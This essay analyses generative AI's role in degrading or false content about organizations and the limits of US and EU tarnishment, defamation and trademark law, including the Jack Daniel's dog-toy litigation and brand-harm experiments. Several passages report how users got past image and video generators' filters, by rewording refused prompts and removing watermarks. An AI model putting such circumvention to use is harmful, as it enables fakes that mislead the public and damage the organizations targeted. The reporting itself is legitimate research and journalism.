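# Generative AI, Reputational Harm to Organizations, and the Limits of Tarnishment Law

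## Cheap degrading content and the laws that might reach it

Generative AI systems turn a short written prompt into a picture, a video or a page of text. Some people use them to degrade organizations, for example by putting a company's logo on something vile, showing its mascot committing a crime or showing vermin in its kitchen. Several bodies of law, all older than the technology, deal with this kind of injury. Trademark law protects the names, logos and other signs by which buyers recognize a business. It also covers tarnishment, which is harm to the reputation of a well-known trademark from associating a similar mark with something degrading, whether or not the association confuses anyone. Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage the reputation of an identifiable person or organization. Other rules protect a person's name, face and voice. Guarantees of free expression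 limit all of these claims and protect much mockery and criticism. Judges and legislators developed most of this law with businesses and publishers in mind as defendants, which had an address and some assets. Generative AI now allows many people who have neither to make degrading content.

### Film posters and a forged whistleblower

In March 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator, which had filters against violence, terrorism and hate speech and a ban on images of real people. By the autumn, users were making pictures that placed cartoon characters in the attacks of 11 September 2001. 404 Media's *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11* described how easily the tool produced such scenes with Kirby, Mickey Mouse or SpongeBob SquarePants. The prompt for one picture mentioned a cockpit and two tall skyscrapers but no attack, which is probably how it passed the filters. The OECD's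 public monitor of AI incidents lists press reports from 4 and 6 October in its entry *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023).

Fake film posters spread in the same weeks. Users had been making posters with the Disney and Pixar logos since at least May, and in October pictures styled as a Pixar film about Hitler and the Holocaust went viral, starting on the anonymous message board 4chan, as 404 Media reported. Disney complained to Microsoft, which briefly refused prompts containing Disney's name. According to UBC Allard School of Law's *Disney Has Taken Notice of AI Generated Pixar Posters*, many of the posters were meant to offend, and they displayed the logo because people associate Disney with family entertainment. The joke worked even if viewers knew that Pixar had not made the film.

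A January 2026 hoax, by contrast, depended on people believing it. A new Reddit account, supposedly belonging to a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company, alleged that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and withheld well-paid orders from those who seemed likely to accept anything. The post drew 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views. Casey Newton, the journalist who runs the newsletter Platformer, asked the poster for proof and received a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge, followed the next morning by an 18-page "confidential" technical paper that carried the name of an Uber research group. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* recounts how the paper, full of charts and formulas, at first fooled Newton. Google's Gemini then detected an invisible watermark showing that Google's own AI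 had generated or edited the badge. When Newton asked for a name, the poster said goodbye and deleted the messaging account.

The viral post named no company, and only the forged evidence, which was sent privately, pointed to Uber. Uber Eats and its competitor DoorDash still had to deny the story. Restaurant Business' *For restaurants, 'fake news' is becoming a real problem* reports that DoorDash's chief executive did so within about a day because the company reasoned that an attack on the industry would hurt its leading firms. According to Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, some news outlets had by then lent the allegations credibility.

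### Who takes part, and what they can hurt

Nearly every such incident involves three actors: the user, who writes the prompt; the provider, the company that develops the generative model or offers it as a service; and the platform, where the result spreads. For the Holocaust posters, the users were an unknown number of anonymous people, the provider was Microsoft, and the first platform was 4chan. For the forged badge, the user was one anonymous person and the provider was Google. The story that the badge was supposed to support spread on Reddit and X.

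The roles can overlap, as on X, where users prompt the chatbot Grok in public and the picture appears on the same service. The provider may also be several companies. Geddes (2024), in *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*, an essay mainly about copyright, distinguishes between those who assemble the training data, those who train the model, those who fine-tune it and those who build it into a product. With Bing Image Creator, for example, Microsoft ran the service and its filters, while the underlying model, DALL-E 3, came from OpenAI. Users also do not always intend the result. In an example from Geddes, someone asks for a male superhero and gets Captain America. Someone who asks a chatbot an honest question and gets a defamatory answer is in much the same position.

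The injuries also differ. Brand value is the commercial worth of what people associate with a name or logo, and an image can lower it without persuading anyone of anything. Disney sought to protect this value in September 2025, when it demanded that the chatbot service Character AI remove user-made chatbots posing as Disney characters. Its letter, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), said Disney would not let the company "hijack its characters, damage its brands", or infringe its copyrights and trademarks.

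Even an organization without a brand can have a reputation for truth, meaning an interest in not having the public believe false things about it. In March 2026, a Facebook page posted a 26-second clip of a man in police uniform shouting at fast-food restaurant staff in the Philippines. VERA Files' *Clip of police officer losing temper at fast food counter AI-GENERATED* (2026) identified it as a fake. The national police sells nothing, but its chief described such videos as direct threats to the organization's integrity and to public trust, according to Manila Bulletin's *PNP warns public vs AI-generated deceptive content vs cops* (2026).

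Personal dignity belongs to human beings. The women whom Grok's users digitally undressed in January 2026 were harmed whether or not they lost income or anyone mistook the pictures for real. An organization can lose customers, donors and trust, but it has no body to expose or feelings to hurt, so a claim based on humiliation has to come from someone who works or speaks for it.

A single item can affect more than one of these interests, and its appearance does not reliably show which. Tjekdet's *AI-videoer med skandaleramt direktør og kinesiske spioner får millioner til at grine* (2026), a Danish report from November, describes a strikingly realistic video in which a Chinese spy seduces Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a bar. The video caused amusement and little worry about misinformation, and the audience apparently took it as comedy despite its realism.

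### What low cost changes

Forgery and ridicule are old, but they have become easier to produce. Newton recalls the forged military documents that misled the American television programme 60 Minutes in 2004. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, written for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested how easily false claims can now be turned into video. They chose 20 false claims then in circulation, none about named public officials, and asked OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to illustrate each one, rewording a refused prompt at most twice. Sora produced 16 of the 20 videos, 11 of them at the first attempt, and a ten-second clip typically took less than five minutes. A free online tool then removed the visible watermark in about four minutes.

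Two of the resulting clips concerned companies. One showed a passenger being removed from a Delta Air Lines flight for wearing a MAGA hat. The other showed a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing the end of a Super Bowl sponsorship that the company does not have. Rubinson and Chomnalez observed that Sora's safeguards for public figures did not seem to extend to brands. Two clips are weak evidence for a general claim about brand protection, especially in generators released since the test. The test does show that by the autumn of 2025, a lack of skill or money was no longer an obstacle to making such clips.

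As a result, an organization that once faced a publisher now faces many makers with very different motives. A content creator on Instagram made a video of rats crawling over fried food at an Indian street stall, one of a series of sensational clips meant to attract engagement, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Video Of Rats Crawling On Food Misleads Netizens*. In Spain, a couple allegedly showed restaurant staff an AI-altered video of insects on the tablecloth to avoid paying the bill, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Video Used in Restaurant Fraud Attempt in Spain* (2026). Sometimes the organization is hardly the target. Elmas (2026), in *AI slop serves up anti-migrant sentiment at Bunnings*, examined a fake picture that replaced the sausage stall outside a store of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings with an Indian food stand. People shared it to stir up feeling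 against migrants, with the chain as a familiar backdrop.

It is hard to say how common such fakes are. The communications chief of the steakhouse chain Texas Roadhouse told Restaurant Business that AI-generated fakes had become a weekly occurrence, and that false stories of every kind turned up almost daily. That is one executive's impression, and several of the stories in the same article, such as a rumour about cameras hidden in the chain's lamps, needed no AI. The article is better evidence of how much work it takes to respond. Chipotle, a burrito chain, has about half a dozen employees watching social media from seven in the morning until midnight, and a fake that one person made in five minutes may occupy such a team for days.

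The apparent effort behind a document is also no longer good evidence that it is genuine. Newton writes that a detailed 18-page paper would once have seemed credible largely because few people would go to such trouble to fool a reporter. A model can now write the paper in minutes and draw the badge in seconds. Professional editors misjudge such material too. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) recounts that Fox News cited an AI-made video as an example of public anger over food stamp abuse and later took the article down.

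Chatbots have not reliably detected AI-made videos. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, removed the watermarks from 20 Sora videos and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Grok failed to identify the video as AI-made in 38 of 40 attempts, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31, with refusals to answer counted as failures. All three wrongly confirmed a fake Delta clip as genuine. Newer models may do better. Gemini did recognize all five images tested from Google's own generator, even without the visible mark, and the same kind of check exposed the Uber badge. This check works when a provider has marked its output and the person checking uses that provider's tool, so a forger can avoid it by choosing another generator.

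The last change is in whom a company can sue. The author of the food delivery hoax vanished, and even a known maker may be unable to pay the sum claimed. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Image Damages Brand Reputation in Taiwan* (2026) reports that a university student used AI to make a picture of a mouse in a package from the clothing brand ALT, which is seeking NT$10 million (roughly US$300,000). Few students could pay that, though a company may sue to deter others or to clear its name in public.

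Rights owners have faced this difficulty before. Geddes notes that it often makes financial sense to sue a wealthy intermediary instead of the individual user, as when entertainment companies sued Sony over its video recorders rather than the people who taped films at home. Rights owners now have the same incentive to sue AI providers and platforms. That incentive does not make those companies legally responsible, and whether a provider is liable for its users' work is a separate question from whether the user did wrong.

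Hyslop (2026), in *Deepfake food fraud threatens global brands*, describes faked photographs of mouldy muffins and of glass in cookies, and says that existing legislation was never designed for this kind of fraud. That is historically correct, but the legislation may still apply, because a false accusation is just as false when AI generates it. It is harder to determine whether a given item makes an accusation at all, whether the injured organization has the kind of right it needs, and whether anyone answerable is within reach of a court.

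### Five test cases

Five invented cases serve to try out each body of law. None of them describes a real organization or person.

- The rat video: a realistic fake video shows rats in the kitchen of a famous restaurant chain.
- The mascot cartoon: an obviously absurd cartoon shows a famous company's mascot as a war criminal.
- The false chatbot answer: a chatbot tells someone that a regional firm was sued for fraud, which never happened.
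- The humiliating image: a fake picture shows a politician in a humiliating situation.
- The charity poster: a realistic poster places the logo of a little-known charity above a racist slogan.

The five cases differ in legally important ways. The restaurant chain and the mascot's owner have famous marks, but the regional firm and the charity do not. A viewer could mistake the rat video for evidence and the charity poster for the charity's own message, but nobody could mistake the cartoon for a report. In the chatbot case, no user set out to harm the firm, and the words come from the provider's system. The politician is the only human victim.

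Trademark law may generally apply where the content uses a name, logo or mascot. Ordinary infringement requires that buyers are likely to be confused about who made or endorsed something. Tarnishment does not require confusion, but in the United States it protects only famous marks, meaning household names. National Law Review's *Trademark Risks in the AI Age* (2025) defines tarnishment by association with inferior or offensive goods or services, and a picture on a message board may not count as either. Defamation is usually the best fit where an audience would come away believing a false fact about an identifiable person or organization, famous or not. Rights in a likeness belong to people, so they could help the politician but not the four organizations. Parody and other protections for free expression can defeat any of these claims. Claims against the provider or the platform also depend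 on secondary liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong, and, in the United States, on Section 230, the statute that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of information provided by others.

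## Tarnishment: what a trademark owner must prove

Tarnishment looks like the most promising claim an organization could bring over a degrading picture, because the trademark owner does not have to show that anyone mistook the picture for the real thing. The owner must prove several other things instead, and the fullest US account of them comes from a dispute about a dog toy, which a federal appeals court decided in August 2026, twelve years after the toy went on sale.

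### A wrong that needs no confusion

Tarnishment is one form of dilution, a wrong against the owner of a mark rather than against buyers. In 1927 the American lawyer Frank Schechter argued that preserving a trademark's uniqueness was the only rational basis for protecting it. He relied on a German case in which the court protected the name of the mouthwash Odol against a seller of steel goods. Few people would expect steel from a mouthwash company, but the court reasoned that the name would lose its selling power if everyone used it. Massachusetts passed the first state statute against dilution in 1947. It covered injury to a business's reputation as well as loss of distinctiveness, and at least 25 states had similar laws by the time Congress acted.

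Congress considered a federal dilution rule in 1988 but dropped it after critics objected that it might restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. The Federal Trademark Dilution Act, which took effect in January 1996, therefore included exceptions for comparative advertising, news and noncommercial use. A House committee gave DuPont shoes, Buick aspirin and Kodak pianos as examples of what the act would stop. In each example, a business sells its own goods under someone else's famous name, which is quite different from putting that name in an ugly picture.

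The Supreme Court first interpreted the 1996 act in *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue* (2003). The Moseleys ran a Kentucky shop called Victor's Secret, which sold adult videos, novelties and a little lingerie. An army colonel saw their advertisement, was offended that a reputable company's name seemed to be attached to tawdry goods, and sent a copy to Victoria's Secret. The Moseleys changed the name to Victor's Little Secret, but the lingerie chain sued anyway and won in two lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that because the act gave a remedy against a use that "causes dilution", the owner had to prove actual dilution, though not lost sales.

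The colonel's reaction was poor evidence of harm because, although he connected the shop with Victoria's Secret, he thought no worse of the chain and blamed only the Moseleys. *Moseley* therefore established that mental association alone does not establish injury. This matters for AI-made pictures because a viewer may recognize the logo, feel disgust and direct all of it at the person who made the picture. Experiments on brand harm can test how often viewers do this. The Court also doubted whether the 1996 text, which defined dilution as a loss of the mark's capacity to identify goods, covered tarnishment.

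Congress settled both points in 2006 with the Trademark Dilution Revision Act (*109th Congress Public Law 312*). The act defined tarnishment expressly and made proof of likely dilution enough. Victoria's Secret won under the new law in 2010.

### The elements of the claim

The current provision, section 1125(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, gives the owner of a famous mark an injunction against anyone who, after the mark became famous, begins to use a mark or trade name in commerce in a way that is likely to tarnish it. The owner need not show competition or economic injury. Tarnishment means an association that arises from the similarity between the two marks and "harms the reputation of the famous mark". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, divides the claim into four elements in its model jury instruction *Trademark Dilution (15 U.S.C.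 § 1125(c))*: the mark is famous and distinctive, the defendant used a mark in commerce, that use began after the owner's mark became famous, and it is likely to cause dilution. Most disputes about tarnishment concern fame, similarity, association and harm.

A mark is famous if the general consuming public of the United States widely recognizes it as a sign of who supplies certain goods or services. Judges consider how long and how widely the owner or others have publicized the mark, how much the owner sells under it, how many people actually recognize it, and whether it is on the federal register. Courts have cited Tiffany, Kodak and Rolls Royce as examples of famous marks. Fame within a niche is not enough, so a manufacturer known to every surgeon in the country but to few patients has no federal dilution claim.

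Similarity is usually easier to prove. Some courts once required the two marks to be identical or nearly so, but the 2006 revision ended that rule. In its 2025 ruling in the dog toy case, *VIP Products LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties Incorporated*, the federal trial court in Arizona compared the marks' appearance, sound and meaning, as courts also do in confusion cases. The standard may be getting stricter again. According to Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who writes about trademark rulings, the Sixth Circuit approved of requiring at least as much similarity for dilution as for confusion in a June 2026 decision in a dispute between the lawn-care company Scotts and Procter & Gamble. People who ask an image generator for a company's logo generally want the real one, so claims over their pictures will seldom fail for lack of similarity.

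The similarity must then bring the famous mark to mind, and that association must be likely to damage the mark's reputation. Courts typically find this damage when someone links the mark to shoddy products or shows it in an unwholesome setting that makes people think less of the owner's product. The strong consensus is that a similar name on sex-related products tarnishes a famous one. A merely unflattering name is weaker evidence. When Starbucks sued a small roaster over a coffee called Charbucks, the Second Circuit observed that people may connect a negative-sounding name with a famous one without thinking less of the famous one.

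A successful owner normally wins an injunction, which is of limited use once other people have copies of a picture. The statute also allows money, but only if the defendant willfully intended to harm the mark's reputation and first used the offending mark after 6 October 2006. Many makers of degrading AI content would meet the intent requirement.

### The uses that the statute exempts

Three exclusions can defeat a claim even when the owner has proved every element. One covers fair use of a famous mark, including comparative advertising and uses that parody, criticize or comment on the mark's owner or its goods. It does not apply if the defendant uses the mark as a source identifier, to tell buyers who makes or sells the defendant's own product. Another exclusion covers all forms of news reporting and news commentary. The broadest covers "any noncommercial use of a mark".

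The leading explanation of "noncommercial" comes from *Mattel, Inc. v. MCA Records, Inc.* (Kozinski, 2002), a case about Aqua's 1997 pop song "Barbie Girl", in which a singer plays Barbie as a "blond bimbo girl". The toymaker Mattel sued the record companies and argued, among other things, that a song unsuitable for young girls tarnished the doll's name. Judge Kozinski found that the song diluted the mark by blurring, because some people who heard the name Barbie would now think of the song as well as the doll. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the song also tarnished the mark.

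Mattel still lost. The 1996 act applied only to a "commercial use in commerce", and the record companies had plainly sold records with Barbie's name on them. If "commercial" had the same meaning in the act's exclusion for noncommercial use, the exclusion would protect nobody, because every use the act reached would fall outside it. Kozinski avoided this result by giving the word its First Amendment meaning in the exclusion, where commercial speech is speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction". The song was sold for money, but it also made fun of Barbie and the values she represents, so its use of her name was noncommercial.

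The opinion drew on an earlier case in which a magazine had digitally altered pictures, including a still from the film *Tootsie* changed to show Dustin Hoffman in a designer gown and high heels. The magazine wanted to sell copies, but this commercial purpose was inseparable from humour and comment on famous films, so the pictures had full constitutional protection. Kozinski also explained why dilution law needs a wide exclusion. An injunction against infringement prevents something like fraud on buyers and usually covers one industry or a few related ones. A dilution injunction can extend to the whole economy even if no one was at risk of being deceived.

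In 2006 Congress removed the word "commercial" from the main rule, which now refers to use "in commerce", and kept the exclusion for noncommercial use. This change eased the contradiction that troubled the court in 2002. The court's definition of noncommercial use is still the natural starting point for a picture that someone makes and posts for amusement, since such a picture usually proposes no sale.

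### Twelve years of litigation over a dog toy

The long case between Jack Daniel's and VIP Products, an Arizona dog toy company, centred on the exclusions. VIP's squeaky rubber toy, "Bad Spaniels", has the square shape, black label and white lettering of the whiskey bottle. Its designer, Elle Phillips, kept a bottle of Jack Daniel's on her desk while she drew. The label changes "Old No. 7" to "Old No. 2", on "your Tennessee carpet", and gives the contents as "43% POO BY VOL." and "100% SMELLY". A notice on the back says the product is not affiliated with the distillery.

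Jack Daniel's demanded in 2014 that VIP stop selling the toy. VIP asked a federal court in Arizona to declare the toy lawful, and Jack Daniel's countersued for infringement and dilution. After a four-day trial without a jury, Judge Stephen McNamee found in 2018 that the toy was likely to confuse buyers and that it tarnished the whiskey's marks. He prohibited VIP from selling the toy.

The Ninth Circuit overturned that result in 2020. It treated the toy as an expressive work and applied the test from Ginger Rogers's lawsuit over the title of a Fellini film. Under that test, an infringement claim can succeed only if the use of the mark has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. On dilution, the court reasoned that the toy's humorous message about Jack Daniel's made the use noncommercial, so VIP should win.

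In *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the Ninth Circuit. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion explained that VIP was using the "Bad Spaniels" name as a source identifier. VIP's own complaint had claimed ownership of the trademark, and its hangtag displayed the Bad Spaniels logo opposite the product line's logo. The special test for expressive works therefore did not apply, and the infringement claim depended on the likelihood of confusion. On dilution, Kagan noted that the fair use exclusion protects parody only when the parodist does not use the mark to identify the source of goods. That limit would have no effect if every parody also counted as noncommercial use, so the noncommercial exclusion does not shield a parody that serves as a source identifier. The Court left open how far that exclusion otherwise reaches.

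A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC*, criticized the Court for misconstruing the exclusion and placed the decision in a longer trend that lets brand owners suppress speech they dislike. The criticism has some support in the text, since the words "any noncommercial use" contain no exception for source identifiers. Kagan's reading does have the advantage of leaving no exclusion redundant. Her reading has a modest practical effect on AI-made content, because few people who post a fake advertisement or an offensive cartoon use the borrowed mark to brand their own goods.

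The case went back to Judge McNamee, who decided it in 2025 on the record of the old trial. VIP won on infringement because Jack Daniel's had not shown a likelihood of confusion, but it lost on tarnishment, and the judge issued a new permanent injunction. In the judge's view, the use of the marks on "a poop-themed dog chew toy" tarnished the whiskey, though the name "Bad Spaniels" in isolation did not.

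That finding depended largely on an expert witness, Itamar Simonson, who used a 1970s model of memory in which a brand is a node in a network, linked to the words, images and feelings it brings to mind. Simonson first asked whether the toy called Jack Daniel's to mind, which it obviously did, and then whether it changed the brand's associations. Simonson testified that the toy added defecation as a further node, and that general research on consumers showed that people feel disgust at food or drink they associate with excrement. The process was largely unconscious, so it did not matter that nobody would believe anything was wrong with the whiskey. Simonson had carried out no study of the toy itself.

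### What the Ninth Circuit decided in 2026

Bloomberg Law's *Jack Daniel's Dilution Win Over Toy Draws 9th Cir. Pushback* (2026) reported that at the appeal hearing on 20 May, the judges asked whether Jack Daniel's had proved the fame of the whole design or only of the name, and doubted the evidence. On 4 August, Judge Smith's opinion for a unanimous panel in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties* (2026) threw out the injunction and ordered judgment for VIP.

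The trial court's main legal error, in the panel's view, was to treat the whiskey's trademarks as one bundle. It had cited the brand's hundreds of millions of dollars in advertising, its sales of more than 75 million cases and an awareness rate of about 98 percent, and had concluded that the marks were famous. Those figures were about Jack Daniel's. An owner has to prove the fame of each mark separately and cannot lend the fame of one mark to another. Only a sign that resembles a famous mark then counts towards tarnishment. Applied to the toy, these two rules removed the words that refer most plainly to excrement:

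| On the whiskey | On the toy | Did it count? |
|---|---|---|
| "Jack Daniel's" | "Bad Spaniels" | Yes. The name is famous, and VIP conceded similarity. |
| The bottle's overall look | The toy's matching look | Yes. The look is famous, and VIP conceded similarity. |
| "Old No. 7" | "Old No. 2" | No. "Old No. 7" is a registered trademark, but nobody had proved that it was famous in its own right. |
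| "40% ALC. BY VOL. (80 PROOF)" | "43% POO BY VOL." | No. The statement of alcohol content is not a trademark. |

Jack Daniel's conceded that "Bad Spaniels" does not itself refer to defecation, but this did not end the case because a harmless-looking mark can still tarnish through its context. Smith gave examples of famous marks, or close imitations of them, used on products that are pornographic, illegal or of poor quality. One was "Newprot", a name close to the cigarette brand Newport, used on cigarettes that may have contained synthetic marijuana.

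It is not entirely clear how this principle fits with the exclusion of "Old No. 2". If context matters, the other words on the label seem to be part of the context in which a buyer reads "Bad Spaniels". The panel did not rely on that distinction alone, since it also considered all of the toy's lavatorial references together and still found the evidence of harm insufficient. In *not with a bang, but with a whimper of whipped dogs*, Tushnet, who had filed a brief on VIP's side in the Supreme Court, reads the ruling as requiring a comparison of mark with mark instead of a general impression. A later court could still treat the surroundings of a famous logo as relevant, and with AI-made pictures the harm usually comes from those surroundings.

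Simonson's testimony failed because it was generic. At most, it showed that people feel disgust when someone connects excrement with food or drink in general. It did not show that a joke on a dog toy, which people are not supposed to eat, has the same effect on a whiskey's reputation, and Smith called that leap "pure conjecture". The statute does not always require a survey or an expert, but Jack Daniel's had built its case on expert evidence and had little else after conceding that the marks it could rely on were not offensive in themselves. *Ninth Circuit Rules that Dilution Is Mark by Mark*, a client briefing from the law firm Fenwick, concludes that courts want consumer evidence about the specific product.

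Such evidence is likely to come from surveys, which have their own problems. In the 2023 Jack Daniel's case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a separate opinion about confusion that courts should be careful with surveys about parodies. Some respondents in that case had assumed that the toymaker must have obtained permission, which is a mistake about the law and weak evidence of who they thought made the toy. Rich brands could afford such surveys and use them to veto mockery. A tarnishment survey would have to measure what people think of the brand and could avoid the mistake about permission, but it would cost no less.

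The panel's last objection was that the expert had ignored the parody. Courts usually describe a parody as conveying both that it is the original and that it is not. When the second message is clear, people are more likely to take the parody as a joke and less likely to think worse of the brand. After the 2023 decision, VIP could no longer rely on parody as an automatic exemption, but parody remained relevant to whether harm was likely. Other appeals courts had already taken a similar view. In a case about Louis Vuitton and another dog toy, the Fourth Circuit had held that a successful parody increases the owner's burden of proving loss of distinctiveness. The Second Circuit had found that a Muppet called Spa'am was unlikely to tarnish the canned meat Spam. Because Jack Daniel's lost on the evidence, the panel did not rule on VIP's argument that the tarnishment provision is unconstitutional.

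### The test in Europe

In the European Union, an owner can bring a comparable claim even if the mark is not a household name. The EU Trade Mark Regulation of 2017 protects a registered mark with a "reputation" against uses that, without due cause, take unfair advantage of or harm its distinctive character or repute. European courts weigh free expression when deciding whether a use has due cause. The United Kingdom's Trade Marks Act 1994 contains nearly the same rule.

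The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *General Motors v Yplon* (1999) that, to have a reputation, a mark must be known to a significant part of the public concerned with the goods or services, in a substantial part of the relevant territory. That public may be specialized. A manufacturer that all surgeons know but few patients have heard of could therefore have a mark with a reputation in Europe, even though it has no dilution claim under the US federal statute.

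The owner still has to show that the public makes a link between the two signs, and that the link causes detriment or unfair advantage. In *L'Oréal v Bellure* (2009), the Court of Justice described detriment to repute, or tarnishment, as a loss in the mark's power of attraction because of how the public perceives the other party's goods or services. This typically happens when those goods or services have a quality that reflects badly on the mark. The owner need not show that the injury has already happened, but must show more than a hypothetical risk. For loss of distinctiveness, the court required more in *Intel v CPM* (2008): evidence that average consumers had changed their economic behaviour, or a serious likelihood that they would. It is less settled whether claims about repute need the same evidence.

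The European rule thus lets more trademark owners sue, but only when the defendant uses the sign in the course of trade and in relation to goods or services. EU law allows member states to protect signs against other uses as well, and the Benelux countries have done so. A private person's offensive picture or video may therefore raise a trademark question in Belgium that it would not raise in the United Kingdom.

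### A video, a cartoon and a poster

If the rat video shows the restaurant chain's real logo, the chain should have no trouble proving fame and similarity, and it can argue likely harm much more easily than Jack Daniel's could. The chain sells food for people, and the video connects that food with vermin, without a joke to soften the effect. A survey of people who had watched the video could supply the specific evidence that Simonson did not.

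The chain would have difficulty showing the kind of use the statute covers. The statute requires an association that arises from the similarity between a famous mark and another mark or trade name, but the rat video contains only the famous mark, and the injury comes from a false story about a kitchen. Even if a court overlooked this, the maker could invoke the noncommercial exclusion, because a video posted to deceive people or attract followers does not propose a sale. Advertising income would probably make no difference, since the magazine with the altered Hoffman picture was also published for profit.

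The chain's one remaining argument is that the exclusion does not cover deliberate lies. Kozinski equated noncommercial speech with speech that has full constitutional protection, and a deliberate lie about a restaurant's hygiene may not have it. The argument looks weak because the exclusion, as worded, depends on whether a use is commercial, not on whether it is honest. If a rival restaurant put the video in an advertisement, the exclusions would be of little help to it. Another part of the same section, which prohibits misrepresenting someone else's goods in commercial advertising, would apply to the video more directly than tarnishment does.

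The owner of the mascot in the cartoon must first prove that the mascot itself is famous. After the 2026 ruling, it isn't enough that the company is a household name, just as the fame of Jack Daniel's wasn't enough for "Old No. 7". Many mascots would meet this test, and the drawing will resemble the original because viewers have to recognize it. The owner must then overcome the exclusions. A cartoon that accuses the company of profiting from a war comments on the owner of the mark, which is fair use as long as the artist does not use the mascot as a brand. If the cartoon uses the mascot only to comment on the war, it fits the parody provision less well, but it is still excluded as noncommercial use.

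If the artist instead started a clothing label with the war-criminal mascot as its logo, the mascot would identify the source of the clothes. Under the 2023 decision, neither exclusion would then protect the artist simply because the logo is a parody. The company would still have to prove likely harm. War crimes are an unwholesome context, but the drawing's absurdity makes harm less likely, and general testimony that people dislike war criminals would fail for the same reason as Simonson's. The company might win with good survey evidence, which makes this the only version of the cartoon that supports a realistic tarnishment claim.

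The charity poster produces the least satisfying result, because donors may well leave, yet the federal tarnishment claim fails at the first element. The charity's mark is not famous, so a court would never reach the question of harm. State law may offer more protection. The Massachusetts statute of 1947, for example, protected business reputation without mentioning fame. The charity could also sue over confusion about who made or approved the poster. That claim does not require fame, but the federal provision applies to uses in connection with goods or services, so it would cover a poster that asks for donations more easily than one that only insults. In Europe, the charity could succeed if it had registered its logo and a significant part of the public concerned with its work knew the logo, but there too it would usually have to connect the poster with trade in goods or services.

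## Whether degrading associations damage a brand

Tarnishment law assumes that a degrading picture can damage a famous brand even when everyone knows that the brand's owner did not make it. Researchers have tested this psychological claim. Some found harm, others found none, and a few found that people chose a brand more often after seeing its name linked to sex or drugs.

### From exposure to changed buying

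The theory that degrading associations damage a brand has four steps. First, someone sees the degrading item. Second, it reminds them of the famous brand. Third, some of their disgust or distrust transfers from the item to the brand. Fourth, they buy less of the brand or switch to a competitor. Any of these steps can fail to happen. In the Victoria's Secret case, the third did not happen for the colonel, who blamed only the shop.

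Judge Richard Posner illustrated the theory with a striptease club called Tiffany. Nobody would think the jeweller owned the club, but Posner expected "the inveterate tendency of the human mind to proceed by association" to spoil the jeweller's image. Buccafusco, Heald and Bu, in *Testing Tarnishment in Trademark and Copyright Law*, complain that legal writers have offered little theory or data to support such predictions.

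Expert witnesses who defend the third step usually rely on the associative network model of memory, as the Jack Daniel's expert did. In this model, a brand is a node linked to other ideas. Seeing the brand name activates its node, and the activation spreads along the links to neighbouring nodes. Repeated experience strengthens links, so the associations of a brand that someone has used for years are hard to change. In *Measuring Trademark Dilution by Tarnishment*, Bedi and Reibstein (2020) explain how an imitation could harm a brand. People probably store the imitation close to the brand it resembles, so when they next see the real brand, the activation may also reach the unpleasant ideas attached to the imitation.

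The model explains how a new link could form but does not predict that the link will do damage. Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for Trademark Dilution in Court and the Lab*, distinguish the link between an imitation and a famous mark from the links between the famous mark and its own qualities. They criticize a survey that Nike used against Nikepal, a seller of laboratory products. In the survey, 87 percent of respondents thought of Nike or its products when they heard the name "Nikepal", and the court accepted this as evidence of dilution. The answers showed only that the name reminded people of Nike, which might even have strengthened the brand. In a later commentary, Beebe and colleagues call this kind of test an invalid measure of dilution. The Jack Daniel's expert, whose testimony the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2026, had similarly not shown that the association would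 cause harm.

### Pornographic posters and cannabis sweets

Buccafusco and colleagues tested sexual associations, which courts most readily presume to be harmful. They told 1,260 people recruited online that cinemas wanted advice on what to show. Participants saw thirty pairs of film posters and picked the film in each pair that they thought would earn a cinema more money. Before choosing between *Titanic* and *Good Will Hunting*, some saw a poster for a real pornographic film called *Bi-Tanic*. If the pornography had tarnished *Titanic*, they should have chosen it less often than people who had seen no pornographic posters. Across ten such pairs, they chose the targeted films slightly more often, and none of the ten films showed a statistically significant drop.

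A second experiment used 931 people whose politics were closer to those of the country as a whole. It also asked about sequels, which a film owner's future income may depend on. The share of sequel choices going to the targeted films was 47.2 percent without the pornographic posters and 44.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who called themselves very socially conservative, the share fell from 53 to 41 percent. That drop was statistically significant against one comparison group but not the other.

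Linford, Sevier and Willis (2023), in *Trademark Tarnishmyths*, applied much the same method to consumer brands with 1,103 participants. Some saw "Enjoy Cocaine" in Coca-Cola's lettering, a cannabis version of Sour Patch Kids called "Stoney Patch Kids", and crude sexual versions of the McDonald's and Titleist logos. Everyone later chose between the real brands and their competitors. People who had seen the degraded logos chose the targeted brands more often than the comparison group did, and rated them as stronger (7.5 versus 6.9 out of 10). A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, asks whether enough people still disapprove of cannabis for it to be a good test. Acceptance of cannabis cannot fully explain the results, because the sexual logos produced a larger increase than the drug-related ones.

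The choice of comparison group may explain part of the increase. Buccafusco and colleagues used two comparison groups, one that saw each targeted film once and one that saw it twice in its ordinary form. People who had seen a film twice chose it less often, perhaps because they did not want to pick the same title again. Linford and colleagues had no group that saw the brands only once.

| Share choosing the targeted film or brand | Saw the original once | Saw the original twice | Saw the degrading version, then the original |
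|---|---|---|---|
| Buccafusco and colleagues, first experiment | 55.2% | 53.3% | 57.6% |
| Buccafusco and colleagues, second experiment | 48.8% | 42.4% | 48.7% |
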